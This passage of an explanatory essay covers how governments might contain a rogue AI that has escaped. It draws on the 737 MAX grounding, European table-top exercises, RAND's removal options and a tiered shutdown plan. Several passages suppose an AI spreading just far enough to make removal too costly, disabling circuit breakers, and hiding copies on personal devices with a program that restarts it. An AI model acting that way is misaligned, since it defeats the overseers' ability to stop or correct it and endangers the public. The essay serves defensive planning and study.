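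On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union and many other countries followed on 12 March. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways. Regulators began grounding the plane only after this second crash, which came 132 days after the first, but within three days they had grounded it nearly everywhere.

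The second crash made the difference largely because it settled what had caused the first. One crash might have been the fault of the pilots or mechanics, but two similar crashes of a new model within five months pointed to the aircraft. People might likewise argue about the cause of a rogue AI's first attack and unite after a second, if they still had the opportunity.

Each regulator could also ban the MAX from its own airspace without the others' agreement, and each ban made the countries that had not acted look reckless. This is an encouraging precedent for shutting down a particular AI model that many companies use, but less so for dealing with escaped copies, because a country that removed them from its own data centres would still be open to attack from machines abroad.

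Every airliner has a registration number and a known operator, so the regulators knew where all 387 planes were. Nobody keeps a similar registry of AI agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that Giella describes, would have a federal agency develop standards for identifying agents, checking who built them and revoking their access. A rogue AI would not register, but if legitimate agents did, unregistered ones would be easier to spot.

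### When officials have to decide

Even officials with a clear chain of command can lose time deciding whether they are in a crisis. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose country faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a powerful AI that the government had helped to fund.

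The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer to tell them how dangerous its model was. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. They wanted help from other countries, but international negotiations were too slow to be useful during the crisis.

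Deciding to act against a rogue AI might be easier in one respect, since nobody would be defending its right to operate. But officials would probably know even less about it than they knew about the criminals. Thresholds agreed in advance would help in both cases because the response could begin without a meeting, just as an overloaded power line trips automatically.

### Global options and their costs

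If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, people would have few good ways to remove it. In 2025 RAND's Michael Vermeer assessed several technical options, which Gruetzemacher summarises. They fall into three groups, all with serious drawbacks.

Some proposals would use AI against a rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue one and delete it, but it would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was chasing, so people might end up with two systems they could not control. Another program, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself so aggressively that the rogue AI would have to compete with it for computing power. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete with a capable AI.

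Another option is to shut down the internet. This would keep the copies from communicating or spreading, but Vermeer thought a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher added that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, though the AI would probably keep spreading in places that stayed connected. People would also lose the network they used for payments, deliveries and talking to one another.

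The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids over a wide area, harming the AI by wrecking much of what people need to live. A government would have to be nearly certain that the alternative was worse and persuade other nuclear powers that the explosions were not an attack on them.

Delay makes people more likely to need these options. On the first day they might need to close only one data centre, but a month later they might have to choose between giving up the internet and leaving the AI running. An AI that understood this might try to spread just far enough that nobody would accept the losses involved in removing it.

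### Planning the first hours

Gruetzemacher has tried to turn such choices into a plan, by sorting responses according to how much they would disrupt:

- **Class 0** affects no more than a single data centre. People watch the AI more closely, isolate the systems it is using, or deploy another AI against it.
- **Class 1** restricts infrastructure more widely. Governments might close whole cloud regions, cut parts of the network or disable robots.
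- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity. It could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose control for good.

He expects a sudden jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. The easiest response would therefore be available only briefly.

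Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between accidents and adversaries. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another so quickly that people lose control, without any of the systems intending it. Automatic circuit breakers suit this case, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast or shut down nuclear reactors when readings exceed safe limits. A rogue AI would be an adversary that adapts to what people do. He would respond to it with deliberate steps of increasing severity, each approved at a higher level of government and kept in place until people had confirmed that it was safe to stop.

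This is a sensible way to avoid overreacting, but it means the fastest tools are mainly for accidents and the slower ones are for rogue AIs. Each approval delays the decision. Gruetzemacher admits that officials may be unable to get strong evidence quickly, and suggests that automatic breakers with very high thresholds might be justified if an AI had prevented people from responding in the usual way. But an automatic Class 2 shutdown would also be dangerous, since a false alarm could cut off power to a country that was not under attack.

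A less disruptive compromise would be to automate only the smallest steps. If a data centre disconnected itself whenever its monitoring failed, a false alarm would waste a few hours of work, and people would have longer to argue about the larger measures. Gruetzemacher says circuit breakers should fail safe in this way, so that an AI that disabled the breaker would be disconnected.

Even after a rogue AI was contained, it might start again when people restored the machines. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI after finding reports that governments are relaxing their restrictions. To be confident of preventing this, people might have to replace a lot of hardware or leave parts of the network disconnected for years. The pressure to reconnect would grow every day, particularly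 if the AI had shown no activity since the shutdown.

Most of these plans have not yet been put into practice. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told a security conference in August that fully automated attacks had become real, but that nobody had demonstrated a fully automated defence to match them. Until somebody does, automated attacks may move faster than much of the response, which still depends on people meeting to make decisions.

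### Timing both sides

Researchers could measure much of this race in advance through drills. Cloud companies could let an outside team hide copies of a harmless program on several companies' machines. The team would then give one company a single clue and time how long the companies took to remove every copy. Repeating the drill with ten, 100 and 1,000 copies would show whether the difficulty grows as quickly as the calculation above suggests. The companies should not know the date beforehand, and some drills should begin on a holiday weekend.

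How fast the AI could spread needs a separate test. Researchers could ask a capable model to spread as far as it could on a closed network with realistic defences, and record how long the number of copies took to double. Suppose the companies needed ten days to complete the drill. That delay would hardly matter if the copies took a month to double, but if they took three days, there would be about ten times as many by the end.

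Shamir and colleagues could use their exercise to test whether a threshold for action agreed in advance shortens the time to decide, by giving one to half of the groups and timing both halves. Including some false alarms would help, because a rule that makes officials act sooner may also make them act when there is no threat.

Public anger is the hardest part to test, because no experiment can ethically reproduce a mass killing. But pollsters could ask a set of questions now and repeat them in the days after any serious incident. They should ask about sacrifices as well as opinions, for example whether people would accept a week without AI at work, or without online banking, while engineers searched for the attacker. If support for an off switch fell from 86 percent to 30 percent once people considered what they would have to give up, governments would need to know that before relying on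 public support.
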